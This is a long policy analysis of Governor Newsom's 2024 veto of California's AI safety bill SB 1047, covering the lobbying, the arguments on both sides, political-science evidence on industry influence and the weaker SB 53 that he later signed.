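On 21 August, Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom on behalf of Anthropic. The company now believed that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though Amodei added that "we are not certain of this" (Anthropic, 2024). The first benefit he listed was that every frontier lab would have to adopt a safety plan and be honest about it. At the time, nothing prevented a lab from misleading the public about its tests. He also thought that serious misuse might be possible within one to three years and that Congress would probably not act in time.

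Amodei still disliked the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm, and he worried that auditors might lose sight of the main safety questions. He partly blamed the bill's supporters for the size of the opposition, because they had been slow to remove unnecessary burdens. He did not ask Newsom to sign. His letter is still useful evidence about the cost of complying, because Anthropic would have had the same duties as OpenAI and Google, with far less money than Google, and it considered them manageable.

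### Lobbyists and money

Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney to lobby Newsom for a veto, The American Prospect reported, citing Fast Company. Kinney and the governor had been friends for decades, according to Capitol Weekly, and Kinney's firm was one of the highest-earning lobbying businesses in California. KQED's *As the Revolving Door Turns, a Capitol Fixer Is Poised to Ascend* reported that he had joined Newsom's transition team in 2018. Newsom notoriously attended Kinney's birthday dinner at the French Laundry restaurant in breach of the state's COVID rules. Y Combinator formally lobbied in California for the first time and hired someone else with close ties to Newsom.

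Several of the governor's donors also had views on the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* lists more than half a dozen technology executives and investors who each gave over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 recall attempt, including Ron Conway, an investor who opposed SB 1047. They gave the money three years before the bill existed. Like the choice of lobbyists, the donations are evidence that opponents could reach Newsom, but not of what he thought of their arguments.

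Google and Meta together spent nearly $800,000 in the first half of 2024 lobbying on dozens of policies, including SB 1047. Google averaged about $261,000 a quarter, so about $520,000 of the total was Google's and about $270,000 was Meta's.

Google then spent $10.7 million on lobbying between July and September, the quarter of SB 1047's final votes and veto. This was nearly 90 times as much as in the same months of 2023. LAist's *Why no one spent more than Google to lobby California officials* found that most of the money went to two groups that ran advertisements against two other bills, which would have made technology platforms pay for news. The Computer and Communications Industry Association received $7 million, and the California Taxpayers Association received $2.75 million. Some accounts have wrongly attributed the whole $10.7 million to SB 1047. Only about $950,000 was left for everything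 else Google lobbied on, which included more than 30 bills. If half of that had gone on SB 1047, it would have been less than 5 per cent of the total.

Wiener thought Google had concentrated on the fight over news. He said of its lobbying on his bill, "It was not a tidal wave of activity", and added that most of the effort was online. Google did not break its spending down by bill, so its disclosure doesn't show how much it spent against SB 1047. Meta spent nearly $366,000 that quarter, a total that also covers all its lobbying of the state. These figures leave out Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which did more of the public campaigning.

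### The campaign for the bill

The bill's supporters had less money than its opponents, but they included famous people. It had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth group that campaigns on AI. The sponsors had rather different aims. The Center for AI Safety wanted protection against catastrophes, while Economic Security's main contribution was the public computing cluster, according to Astral Codex Ten, which cited anonymous supporters of the bill.

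Elon Musk endorsed the bill on 26 August, days after speaking to Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks had helped draft the bill and also advised Musk's xAI on safety. The endorsement helped the bill because Musk disliked both regulation and Wiener, whom he had called an "utter scumbag".

The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the California Federation of Labor Unions also supported the bill. More than 125 people in entertainment signed a letter to Newsom, and the actor Mark Ruffalo posted a video urging him not to "bow to the billionaires", according to Pluribus News' *Newsom vetoes major AI safety bill*. The Future of Life Institute paid for print and online advertisements. The campaign group Accountable Tech sent Newsom a petition with more than 7,000 signatures, but it collected them nationally, so many of the signers may not have been Californians.

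Ball argued that the actors knew little about catastrophic risk and simply disliked AI. Some of them had been interested in such risk for years, but SAG-AFTRA's letter to the governor was mostly about AI copying performers' voices and taking their jobs, neither of which SB 1047 would have addressed.

Newsom's office heard from both sides during September. According to KQED's *California Blinks*, Wiener said that he had met with Andreessen Horowitz, the large technology companies and several of his academic critics, but that the governor's office had not engaged with him while the bill was going through the Legislature. By the time Newsom objected, it was too late for Wiener to amend the bill.

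### Newsom before the veto

Newsom had been cautious about regulating AI from the beginning. Lookout reported that at a symposium in May he said California should respond to calls from within the industry for rules, but warned against over-regulating it. The Chamber quoted that warning in its September letter to him.

Newsom spoke about SB 1047 on 17 September at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference, on stage with the company's chief executive, Marc Benioff. TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024) quoted him as wanting regulation that "supports risk taking, but not recklessness". He worried about the bill's "outsized impact" and its "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". He also said that he couldn't "solve for everything" and had to weigh demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones.

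Newsom repeatedly raised competitiveness. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024). He feared that signing the wrong bills over several years could do the state profound harm, and he called some of the other AI bills on his desk "more surgical".

But he also told the same audience that he felt a deep responsibility to address the more extreme concerns about AI, which he said even its strongest promoters shared. Backstage he had listened to two leaders in the field argue for and against signing. He said afterwards that SB 1047 had "created its own weather system". Describing how persuasive each side could be, he said that with such a bill "it depends on who the last person on the call was".

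### The veto message

The reasons Newsom gave on 29 September differed from those he had given at Dreamforce. He wrote in the veto message that the main question was whether to regulate models by their cost and computing power or by the risks they actually posed. He made three objections to the bill.

The governor's first objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", since small, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. The objection had some merit. The bill gave no state agency the power to lower the $100 million threshold, so it would never have covered a cheap but dangerous model.

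Newsom's objection was still surprising, because he had just been worrying about a chilling effect. Most opponents had complained that the bill would burden too many developers, and supporters had reassured them by pointing to the $100 million threshold. Extending the law to smaller models would have burdened far more companies, including the startups at Y Combinator's event. Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone really held Newsom's view. That goes too far, because the Chamber had made a similar complaint on 6 September, although it was not asking the state to regulate more models.

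A law based on risk could reconcile the two concerns by exempting harmless large models and covering harmful small ones. Legislators would need a test to tell harmful models from harmless ones, and Newsom did not propose one. SB 1047 used cost and computing power as a proxy for risk because a company knows both before it starts training, but may not learn what a model can do until afterwards.

Newsom's second objection was that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. Regulating how people use a model works well for harms such as an unfair loan decision, where the bank using the model can be held responsible. It works less well for the harms SB 1047 addressed, because somebody who wants to build a biological weapon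 will not obey rules about the proper use of AI. Supporters therefore wanted the developer to take precautions before release.

His third objection was about evidence. He wrote that the state should not settle for a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", presumably a study of how quickly and in what ways AI was improving. He cited work at the US AI Safety Institute and his own agencies' analyses of threats to infrastructure as better approaches. Lofgren and Eshoo had also complained of a lack of evidence.

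Newsom rejected several of the opponents' other arguments. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. "Safety protocols must be adopted," he wrote, and there should be severe and enforceable consequences for bad actors. He disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve and with those who thought a state should not regulate matters of national security. He answered OpenAI and the House Democrats directly, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted," especially if Congress did not act. He did not mention open models, the polls or the employee letter.

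### The working group and the other AI laws

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that three experts would help the state develop "responsible guardrails" for AI: Fei-Fei Li; Tino Cuéllar, who sat on a National Academy of Sciences committee on the ethics of computing; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. He also told state agencies to expand their assessments of catastrophic risks, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024). The expert group published its final report the following June.

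The choice of Li annoyed the bill's supporters because she had campaigned against it and had an AI startup. Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, doubted that anything meaningful would result. Li answered that it would make no sense to write safeguards without the people building AI. If her startup was a conflict of interest, she said, so was the much larger influence big technology companies already had over policy.

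Newsom's office counted 17 AI laws that he had signed that season, while MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047* counted 18. Several dealt with deepfakes in elections and pornography, and others with the use of performers' voices and likenesses. Assembly Bill 2013 required developers to disclose information about the data they used to train AI, according to Foley & Lardner (2024). According to UCSF's *Governor Newsom Announces New AI Safety Initiatives* (2024), Assembly Bill 3030 required health care providers to tell patients when AI had written certain messages to them, and Senate Bill 1120 limited how insurers could use AI to decide whether care was necessary.

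Newsom signed other bills that some technology companies had opposed. That year he approved limits on addictive social media feeds for children over the objections of the Chamber of Progress and NetChoice. But on the weekend of the SB 1047 veto he also rejected, for the second year running, a union-backed bill to keep human operators in heavy self-driving trucks.

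## Whether one veto shows that industry outweighed the public

Supporters of SB 1047 quickly drew a lesson from the veto. In Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support for Accountability* (2024), issued the same day, the co-sponsor's director wrote that the bill's failure "demonstrates the enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry". An editorial in an AI newsletter, Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, made the same case at greater length. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

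1. Most California voters wanted the bill to become law.
2. A concentrated interest, meaning a small group whose members each had enough at stake to make lobbying worthwhile, opposed it.
3. The bill did not become law.
4. Therefore the concentrated interest outweighed the public.

The argument's premises are roughly true, but they don't show that industry outweighed the public. Most voters supported the bill once a pollster described it to them, though few knew of it beforehand. Most of the large AI companies opposed it, but Anthropic and xAI gave it some support.

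### Getting one's way and having influence

Congruence is a match between a policy and what the majority prefers, whatever the cause. Influence is how much a group's preference changes the outcome from what it would otherwise have been. The polls and the veto show a lack of congruence, but the claim that industry outweighed the public is about influence.

Judging whether the industry influenced Newsom requires knowing what he would have done if the companies had stayed neutral. Judging whether it outweighed the public also requires knowing what he would have done if voters had been indifferent.

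Suppose the bill had a 20 per cent chance of getting the governor's signature. The chance would have been 25 per cent if the industry had been neutral, and 5 per cent if voters had been indifferent. Industry opposition then lowered the chance by 5 percentage points, and public support raised it by 15. The public would have had three times as much influence as the industry, but a veto would still have been likely.

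Now suppose the bill's chance would have been 60 per cent with a neutral industry and 19 per cent with indifferent voters. Then the industry lowered the bill's chance by 40 points and the public raised it by only one. The veto is equally likely in both cases, so it can't show which is closer to the truth.

### How often majorities lose

State governments often go against majority opinion, even on issues that don't involve the technology industry. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated each state's public support for 39 policies in eight areas, including health care, education and abortion. State policy matched the majority's preference only about half the time.

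Lax and Phillips also found that public opinion had a strong effect on policy. The two findings are compatible. If every state adopted a policy only when support reached 65 per cent, opinion would completely determine policy, yet majorities of 55 or 60 per cent would always lose. A majority's defeat is therefore poor evidence that officials ignore the public.

Policy matched public opinion more often on more salient issues. *Democratic Deficit on Salient Issues*, a follow-up on seven health and immigration policies, also found that states were more likely to bring a policy into line with opinion when the majority was lopsided. Public opinion on SB 1047 was fairly lopsided, but the bill had very low salience.

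Individual legislators match majority opinion somewhat more often than policies do. Matsusaka (2025) found that they voted with the majority 66 per cent of the time. In an earlier version of the work, he compared legislators' votes with referendum results on the same laws and concluded that legislators mostly followed their own views. If governors behave similarly, Newsom's own opinion of the bill deserves at least as much attention as his donors.

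People who think that money outweighs voters usually cite *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), a study of federal policy by Gilens and Page. The study covered 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed policy change. Gilens and Page recorded whether each change happened within four years, then compared the outcomes with the preferences of middle-income people, the preferences of people at the 90th income percentile, and the balance of powerful interest groups for and against the change.

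The preferences of middle-income people, affluent people and interest groups each predicted policy when Gilens and Page looked at them separately. When they put all three into one statistical model, the coefficient for middle-income people fell from 0.64 to 0.03, which is practically zero. The coefficient was 0.76 for affluent people and 0.56 for interest groups. With the preferences of those two groups held neutral, the chance of a policy change was about 30 per cent whether few or most middle-income people wanted it.

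Other researchers soon challenged the result for middle-income people. Affluent and middle-income people want mostly the same things, which makes it hard to tell whose wishes officials are following. Bashir (2015) simulated data with the same overlap and set the true coefficient for middle-income people at about 0.4. In more than a fifth of his trials, Gilens and Page's method estimated it at practically zero. Gilens disputed the simulation the following year.

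Another objection, from Peter Enns, is that even when rich and middle-income people's support for a policy differed by more than 10 points, the two groups tended to rank policies in a similar order. Officials who followed only middle-income people would therefore have produced much the same results. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When Do the Rich Win?* that the two groups agreed on more than 90 per cent of questions. When they disagreed, the rich won only 53 per cent of the time.

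These objections matter for claims about oligarchy but less for SB 1047, which did not set rich voters against middle-income ones. Gilens and Page's estimate for interest groups is more relevant here and harder to dismiss. The overlap that worried Bashir doesn't affect it much, because the groups' positions had almost no correlation with what middle-income people wanted (0.04). One business group had about as much effect as one mass-membership group, but business groups had more effect in total, mainly because about twice as many of them took part in each dispute.

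But even with these estimates, one can infer little from a single failure. Proposals that five powerful groups strongly opposed and none supported failed 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 70 per cent when interest groups were evenly balanced. Failure was thus only 1.2 times as likely under strong opposition as when groups were evenly balanced. Change is hard to achieve in American politics, and even when 80 per cent of the public favoured a change, it happened only 43 per cent of the time.

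SB 1047 had already passed both houses, so it had a better chance of becoming law than a typical idea in a survey. The figures also come from federal policy, and interest groups may choose to oppose proposals that officials already dislike. There seems to be no comparable study of AI laws, and states have passed too few for such a study to be very informative.

### How unusual the veto was

Vetoes are not rare in California. Newsom vetoed 189 of the 1,206 bills he received in 2024, or 15.7 per cent, according to *Some Stats on 2024 Gubernatorial Bill Actions* (Micheli, 2024). The average over the previous decade was about 15 per cent. Micheli reported that Newsom vetoed 13.4 per cent the next year.

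Many of these vetoes had nothing to do with the merits of the policy. LAist's *Gavin Newsom vetoed 1 of every 5 bills in front of him* (2024) counted 183 vetoes and attributed about 40 per cent to budget concerns and about 37 per cent to objections to the policy. That makes roughly 68 vetoes on policy grounds, or one for every 18 bills. A veto like that of SB 1047 was therefore unusual enough to need some explanation. But most bills are routine and have no serious opponents, so the average is a poor guide to how likely a bill this contentious was to be vetoed.

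### Lobbying and access

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson explained why small groups often beat large ones. Everyone in a group benefits from a successful campaign, even those who contributed nothing, so members of a large group have little reason to contribute.

Suppose a $1 million campaign raises the chance of a veto by 10 percentage points. A company that would save $20 million from a veto can expect to gain $2 million from the campaign, so it is worth paying for. Suppose also that 20 million voters each value the bill at $10, or $200 million in total. A voter who gives $1 to an equally effective campaign for the bill raises its chances by only a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point, which is worth a ten-thousandth of a cent to that voter.

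Olson's theory explains why the industry was well organised, but it can't show that the industry changed Newsom's mind. The bill's supporters had also partly overcome the difficulty of organising, because several nonprofits and unions cared enough to campaign for it.

The opponents had access to Newsom, including through a lobbyist who was an old friend of his. Astral Codex Ten pointed out that Ron Conway donated to Newsom's campaign against the recall and helped rally the technology industry behind it. Newsom also had personal ties to the industry. The Los Angeles Times reported that Google's founders were on the guest list for his 2008 wedding, and that Marc Benioff, who interviewed him at Dreamforce, is godfather to his oldest child.

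People with access to the governor's office wanted different things, so access is weaker evidence than it seems. Industry insiders on both sides lobbied the office heavily, according to KQED. Conway had stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and the French lab Mistral, as Transformer noted. OpenAI opposed the bill and Anthropic cautiously supported it, so his investments don't make his motive obvious. Astral Codex Ten was sure that he had influence but admitted to not fully understanding why he opposed the bill.

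Newsom had also warned against over-regulating AI in May, before the most visible part of the campaign against the bill. And he signed Assembly Bill 2013, which the labs had good reason to dislike. From 2026, it would make AI developers publish the sources or owners of their training data and say whether any of it was under copyright. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and supported SB 1047, thought this could be a serious problem for companies that had used material without permission, because they would be easier to sue. A governor who simply did what the labs wanted would probably have vetoed AB 2013.

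### Fear of losing the industry

Businesses can influence a government without lobbying it. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), Charles Lindblom argued that business has a "privileged position" because officials depend on it for jobs and investment. If a law makes companies invest elsewhere, voters blame the politicians in office. Politicians know this, so they avoid such laws without being asked. Political scientists call this structural power.

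Newsom's repeated remarks about California's dominance in AI fit Lindblom's account well. The state also had to close a $56 billion budget gap over two years, according to LAist, and the California Chamber of Commerce had warned him about lost tax revenue. Todd O'Boyle of the Chamber of Progress, the tech industry group, told the Los Angeles Times that a healthy tech sector was critical to paying for California's social safety net. He was arguing that Newsom was not too close to the industry, but the dependence he described is almost exactly the kind Lindblom meant.

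Whether companies would have left is less clear. Wiener argued that the bill would also apply to developers outside California, in which case moving would not have exempted them. Newsom might still have worried that they would leave, since structural power depends on what officials fear, even if they are wrong.

Mowshowitz looked for evidence of the bill's cost to the industry in share prices. On 17 September, the day of Newsom's remarks at Dreamforce, the bill's chances on the prediction market Polymarket fell from 46 to 20 per cent. The big AI companies' share prices did not noticeably react that day or on the first trading day after the veto. He concluded that the bill could not have been a substantial threat to the industry, because if it had been, shares in Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly all of the industry, would have risen.

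This test could only have detected a very large effect. Suppose investors expected the bill to reduce Nvidia's value by 5 per cent. A 26-point fall in the bill's chances should then have raised the share price by 0.26 × 5, or 1.3 per cent, which was an ordinary day's movement for Nvidia in 2024. The test counts against predictions that SB 1047 would devastate the industry. It can't rule out smaller costs, and it doesn't cover startups, which have no public share price.

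### Newsom's own judgement

Mowshowitz did not believe the reason Newsom gave in his veto message, that the bill covered only the largest models. He asked whether a lower threshold would have made Newsom more likely to sign and answered, "Of course not." He also quoted a critic who pointed out that Newsom could have told Wiener's office at any time that the bill did not go far enough. These are good reasons to doubt that Newsom vetoed the bill because of the objection he stated.

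These are not good reasons to conclude that lobbyists decided the veto. Mowshowitz himself offered three explanations: worry about innovation, successful lobbying, and Newsom's presidential ambitions. He allowed that Newsom might have believed the bill would do harm, which would be a judgement on the merits even if Newsom's official account of the veto was misleading. Newsom had said at Dreamforce that he was worried about a chilling effect, and a politician may prefer calling a popular safety bill too narrow to calling it bad for business.

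Dean Ball, who had opposed the bill, was more charitable. In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published the day after the veto, he called Newsom wise to reject a bill that tried to do too much at once. He noted that people had argued mostly about liability, and hardly anyone had discussed the identity checks on customers of large computing clusters. He also took seriously Newsom's promise to regulate AI further. But Mowshowitz quotes him as guessing that Newsom had timed the veto to coincide with a San Francisco 49ers football game so that fewer people would notice. Newsom had few other dates to choose from, because his deadline was the next day.

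Some commentators accepted the veto message more readily. Strange Loop Canon's *AI Bill Vetoed, What's Next* took Newsom at his word that he objected to regulating a model's general capabilities rather than its uses. *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047 Could Lead to Safer*, from the free-market think tank AEI, said that Newsom had agreed with critics of the bill's liability rules, but the veto message does not mention liability.

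Newsom's record offers some support for the charitable view, because he seems to have been inclined to think that new rules for technology were too early or too clumsy. In 2013 he wrote a book urging governments to adopt new technology faster. The Los Angeles Times traced his interest in politics partly to his irritation at a rule that made him install a mop sink in his carpeted wine shop. In the same season as the SB 1047 veto, according to LAist, he also vetoed a bill restricting the use of AI in public call centres, calling it premature.

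LAist also reported a veto that makes Newsom's reasoning look less consistent. He rejected another Wiener bill, which would have required new cars to warn speeding drivers, partly because it would create a "patchwork of regulations" and interfere with federal studies. Opponents of SB 1047 had made the same patchwork argument, yet he wrote in his SB 1047 veto message that a California-only approach might well be warranted.

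Newsom's veto could have reflected both his own judgement and industry influence. He had known technology executives for decades, and they may have shaped his views on regulation long before Wiener wrote the bill. If so, the industry could have greatly influenced a decision he made sincerely, though the 2024 lobbying campaign might have added very little to that influence.

### Ambition and public inattention

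Without evidence of what Newsom or his advisers thought at the time, presidential ambition could explain signing the bill almost as well as vetoing it. Transformer argued that Newsom could not risk alienating powerful donors because he wanted to be president. Many people did expect him to run, and a presidential campaign needs a lot of money. But national polls showed support for the bill, and if he had signed it, he could have told Democratic primary voters that he had stood up to Google and Meta. Transformer itself suggested that the veto might prove a grave miscalculation.

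Voters' lack of attention explains why Newsom could safely veto the bill, but not why he wanted to. Mowshowitz conceded that most voters had not thought about the bill and did not much care.

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper compared political fights over corporate takeovers in several rich countries. He argued that managers usually get the rules they want when voters aren't paying attention, because politicians gain little by mastering a technical subject and tend to rely on the managers' expertise. Managers lose much of this advantage once the subject becomes important to voters.

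SB 1047 was only partly a case of quiet politics. It was technical and few voters followed it, but newspapers, film stars and members of Congress argued about it for months. Newsom also did not have to rely on the companies for expertise, because some of the world's best-known AI researchers had written to him in favour of the bill. Culpepper's theory therefore suggests that the industry had an advantage, but a smaller one than on an issue discussed only within the industry.

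### Why the Legislature passed the bill

SB 1047 passed both houses even though companies opposed it there and legislators, like the governor, need campaign money. That is odd if the industry was powerful enough to defeat the public.

Part of the answer is that a bill has to pass every stage to become law, so its opponents need to win only once. A bill with an 80 per cent chance at each of four stages becomes law only 41 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). To stop SB 1047 in the final votes, opponents would have had to take away eight votes in the Assembly or ten in the Senate. After it passed, they needed to persuade only the governor.

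The governor was also responsible for the whole state's economy and had to balance its budget, so a threat to tax revenue would have worried him more than it worried most legislators. Legislators could vote for a popular bill knowing that he might veto it, which would spare them the blame if it went wrong. It is plausible that some did this, but none seems to have admitted to it.

The opponents had partial success in the Legislature. After the August amendments, the AI critic Gary Marcus told KQED that the bill had been "watered down". The amendments are better evidence of industry influence than the veto, because Anthropic had asked in writing for several of the changes, including some that went against what voters told pollsters. No comparable evidence links a company's request to Newsom's decision.

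Supporters of the bill have to apply the same standard to its passage. The Legislature voted in line with public opinion, but that doesn't show that public opinion caused the vote, any more than a veto at odds with public opinion shows that companies caused the veto. Astral Codex Ten called the average Californian the bill's most important supporter and suggested that such backing helped it pass, but many legislators may have just agreed with Wiener.

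### How much the veto should change one's mind

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an event supports one explanation over another. It is the probability of the event under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. Under Bayes' theorem, multiplying the odds before the event by this ratio gives the odds after it.

The probabilities below are invented for illustration. Suppose that a veto was 90 per cent likely if industry dominated Newsom's decisions on AI, and 80 per cent likely if he was using his own cautious judgement. Someone who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely should then calculate:

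odds of industry dominance = 1 × (0.90 / 0.80) = 1.125.

Odds of 1.125 to 1 are a probability of about 53 per cent, so the veto has raised this person's estimate by only three points from 50. Reaching odds of ten to one from vetoes alone would take about twenty of them, each independent and equally weak as evidence.

The veto does count against a third view, that Newsom generally did what most voters wanted. Suppose that all three views were equally likely at first, and that a veto was only 20 per cent likely on this third view. After the veto, the probabilities are 47 per cent for industry dominance, 42 per cent for cautious judgement and 11 per cent for following the majority. The common argument mistakenly treats evidence that Newsom did not follow the majority as evidence that industry decided the outcome.

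The veto would be stronger evidence of industry dominance if a cautious but independent governor would probably have signed the bill. If such a governor had a 30 per cent chance of vetoing it, for example, the ratio would be three. The best reason to put that chance much higher is that Newsom had been wary of regulating AI from the start.

### What each explanation predicts

Later bills could separate the explanations better than the veto did, because the explanations don't all predict the same decisions.

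| Explanation | Newsom should sign | Newsom should veto |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying and access | Bills that the largest labs have stopped fighting | Bills that they still strongly oppose, even if he has no other objection |
| Fear of losing the industry | Bills with low costs, or duties that companies would also face elsewhere | Costly duties that apply only in California, even without much lobbying |
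| His own judgement | Bills that answer his objections, even over the labs' opposition | Bills that repeat what he objected to, even if the labs accept them |
| National ambition | Bills that would help him with Democratic voters or donors across the country | Bills that would hurt him with them |

The low-salience explanation predicts a trend rather than a particular decision. If low salience left Newsom free to ignore the public, popular bills should do better as voters come to care more about AI, especially after a serious accident. Mowshowitz also thought that growing salience, an incident or a much more capable model might change Newsom's position.

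If Newsom meant the reasons in his veto message, he should have preferred a later bill that covered dangerous small models or concentrated on high-risk uses. If he signed one that again applied only to the largest developers, his stated objection would look less sincere. Even then, lobbyists might not have decided the veto, because he could have had his own worries about costs and liability. According to Transformer, a more expansive bill had even less chance of passing. Ball and Mowshowitz both saw rules for particular uses as a serious possibility and feared them. Ball described how businesses might have to file paperwork for every new use of AI.

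Ball suggested dividing SB 1047 into smaller bills on audits, whistleblowers or transparency. If Newsom signed one of those, it would be weak evidence that he had been sincere about the veto, because nearly every explanation of the veto predicts that he would sign a modest bill. Such a bill would also cost the labs less, give them less reason to lobby and make them less likely to leave.

Another veto could be just as ambiguous. In 2025 Newsom vetoed Assembly Bill 1064, which would have restricted children's use of conversational AI, because he feared it might amount to a total ban for minors. R Street's *America's AI future lies in the hands of California's governor* praised the veto as regulatory humility, but it also benefited companies that sell chatbots. The most informative case would be a costly bill that met Newsom's stated objections but still faced opposition from the largest labs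 when it reached his desk.

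## What happened to the laws that followed

The next frontier AI bill to reach Newsom, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), was also by Wiener and required much less of the labs than SB 1047. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. New York enacted a similar law that December, and Illinois followed in July 2026. Companies usually won changes to these bills before they became law. One interpretation is that public opinion affects whether a law passes and industry influences its contents.

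### From the working group's report to SB 53

The experts whom Newsom appointed on the day of the veto published their final report on 17 June 2025. They recommended a policy of "trust but verify", in which labs would disclose how they assess and reduce risks and outsiders could check. They did not endorse any bill. They compared the labs to tobacco companies, which had known that smoking caused lung cancer and concealed it. Evidence that AI models could help novices with biological and other weapons had grown even since the group's draft in March, according to a passage quoted in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Fei-Fei Li was among the group's leaders, which made it hard for opponents of SB 1047 to dismiss the report as the work of the bill's supporters.

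In July Wiener rewrote SB 53, until then a smaller bill, around these ideas. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that he and legislators with similar bills elsewhere left out SB 1047's liability for developers. They focused on transparency partly because of the controversy over the vetoed bill.

SB 53 then lost much of its force, largely in amendments of early September, days before the final votes. In the official analysis for legislators, California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), staff explained that the Legislature had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Among other things, the amendments:

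- dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030;
- raised the annual revenue at which a developer faces the main duties from $100 million to $500 million;
- took away the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers;
- removed contractors from the whistleblower clauses;
- let labs keep risk assessments of models they use internally out of public view;
- cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

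The San Francisco Public Press investigated these late changes. It found that the $10 million maximum penalty had applied to catastrophic incidents, so the penalty for the most serious violations was cut the most. It also found that labs no longer had to report the theft of a model's code unless someone was physically harmed. Wiener told a reporter that he could not recall the details of the amendments, and his office would not name the people involved. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, the youth group that co-sponsored the bill, said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about whistleblowers who might reveal trade secrets or cause unfair publicity. Wiener's staff acknowledged talks with TechNet, a trade group, and said that Anthropic had given "technical assistance".

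This is much better evidence of industry influence than anything known about the 2024 veto. Companies objected to particular provisions, a co-sponsor described their pressure, and legislative staff linked the amendments to the objections. The evidence doesn't show which company obtained which change, and Wiener may also have offered some of the cuts to improve the bill's chances with Newsom.

The Public Press was most critical of the whistleblower clauses. The working group had argued for covering contractors and other third parties, but SB 53 itself protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. These employees can warn of a danger before anyone is hurt if it could cause a catastrophe, and can report a breach of the law's disclosure rules at any time, so the article's comparison table goes too far in stating that the law protects nobody who speaks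 up before harm occurs. Older California law also protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law, which should include violations of SB 53. But SB 53 leaves out ordinary engineers and contractors who see something dangerous but legal, whom SB 1047 would have covered.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million | Same computing threshold, but the main duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
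| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety protocol; no release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on each new model |
| Liability | Duty to take reasonable care, with damages available to the state | No new liability for harm |
| Audits | Independent audit every year | None |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down | No such duty |
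| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30%, but only after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with no harm needed |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and advisers | Employees in safety roles |
| New agency | Board of Frontier Models | None; the state's emergency office receives reports |

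If a lab spent $1 billion on computing power to train a model, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53. But SB 53 lets the attorney general seek a fine when a lab fails to publish or follow its framework, even if nothing went wrong. The law also requires labs to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. They must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

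### What Newsom's signature shows

Anthropic supported SB 53, telling the committee that it preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. It also said the bill would formalise what it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already did, which meant the law required little change from those companies.

Reports differ on whether Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. Government Technology placed them among its most vocal opponents, but neither appears on the committee's list of registered opponents. Tech Policy Press quoted Meta calling the law "a positive step" and OpenAI saying it was pleased. They may have disliked earlier versions and accepted the last one. Trade groups that included some of these companies still asked Newsom to veto the bill.

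The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade group objected that the bill applied based on a developer's size instead of a model's risk. They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as a small developer with a powerful model. Newsom's working group had used the same example to warn against thresholds based on company size.

Newsom signed SB 53 even though it didn't resolve his main complaint about SB 1047, that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. SB 53 keeps the same computing threshold and adds a revenue test. Like SB 1047, it doesn't distinguish high-risk uses, which was his second complaint. It does more to meet his third, about evidence, since Wiener drew on the working group's report. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025), he said the law struck a balance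 between protecting communities and letting the industry thrive. He did not mention SB 1047 or explain what had become of his first objection.

That objection now looks like a poor explanation of the veto. According to the United States Studies Centre, Wiener has described SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law. A governor worried about liability and costs would have vetoed the first and signed the second. But nearly every explanation of the veto implies that he would sign a modest bill, so his signing SB 53 doesn't show where that worry came from.

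The governor's office had also become easier to work with. Wiener thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation", whereas in 2024 he had heard Newsom's objections too late to act on them.

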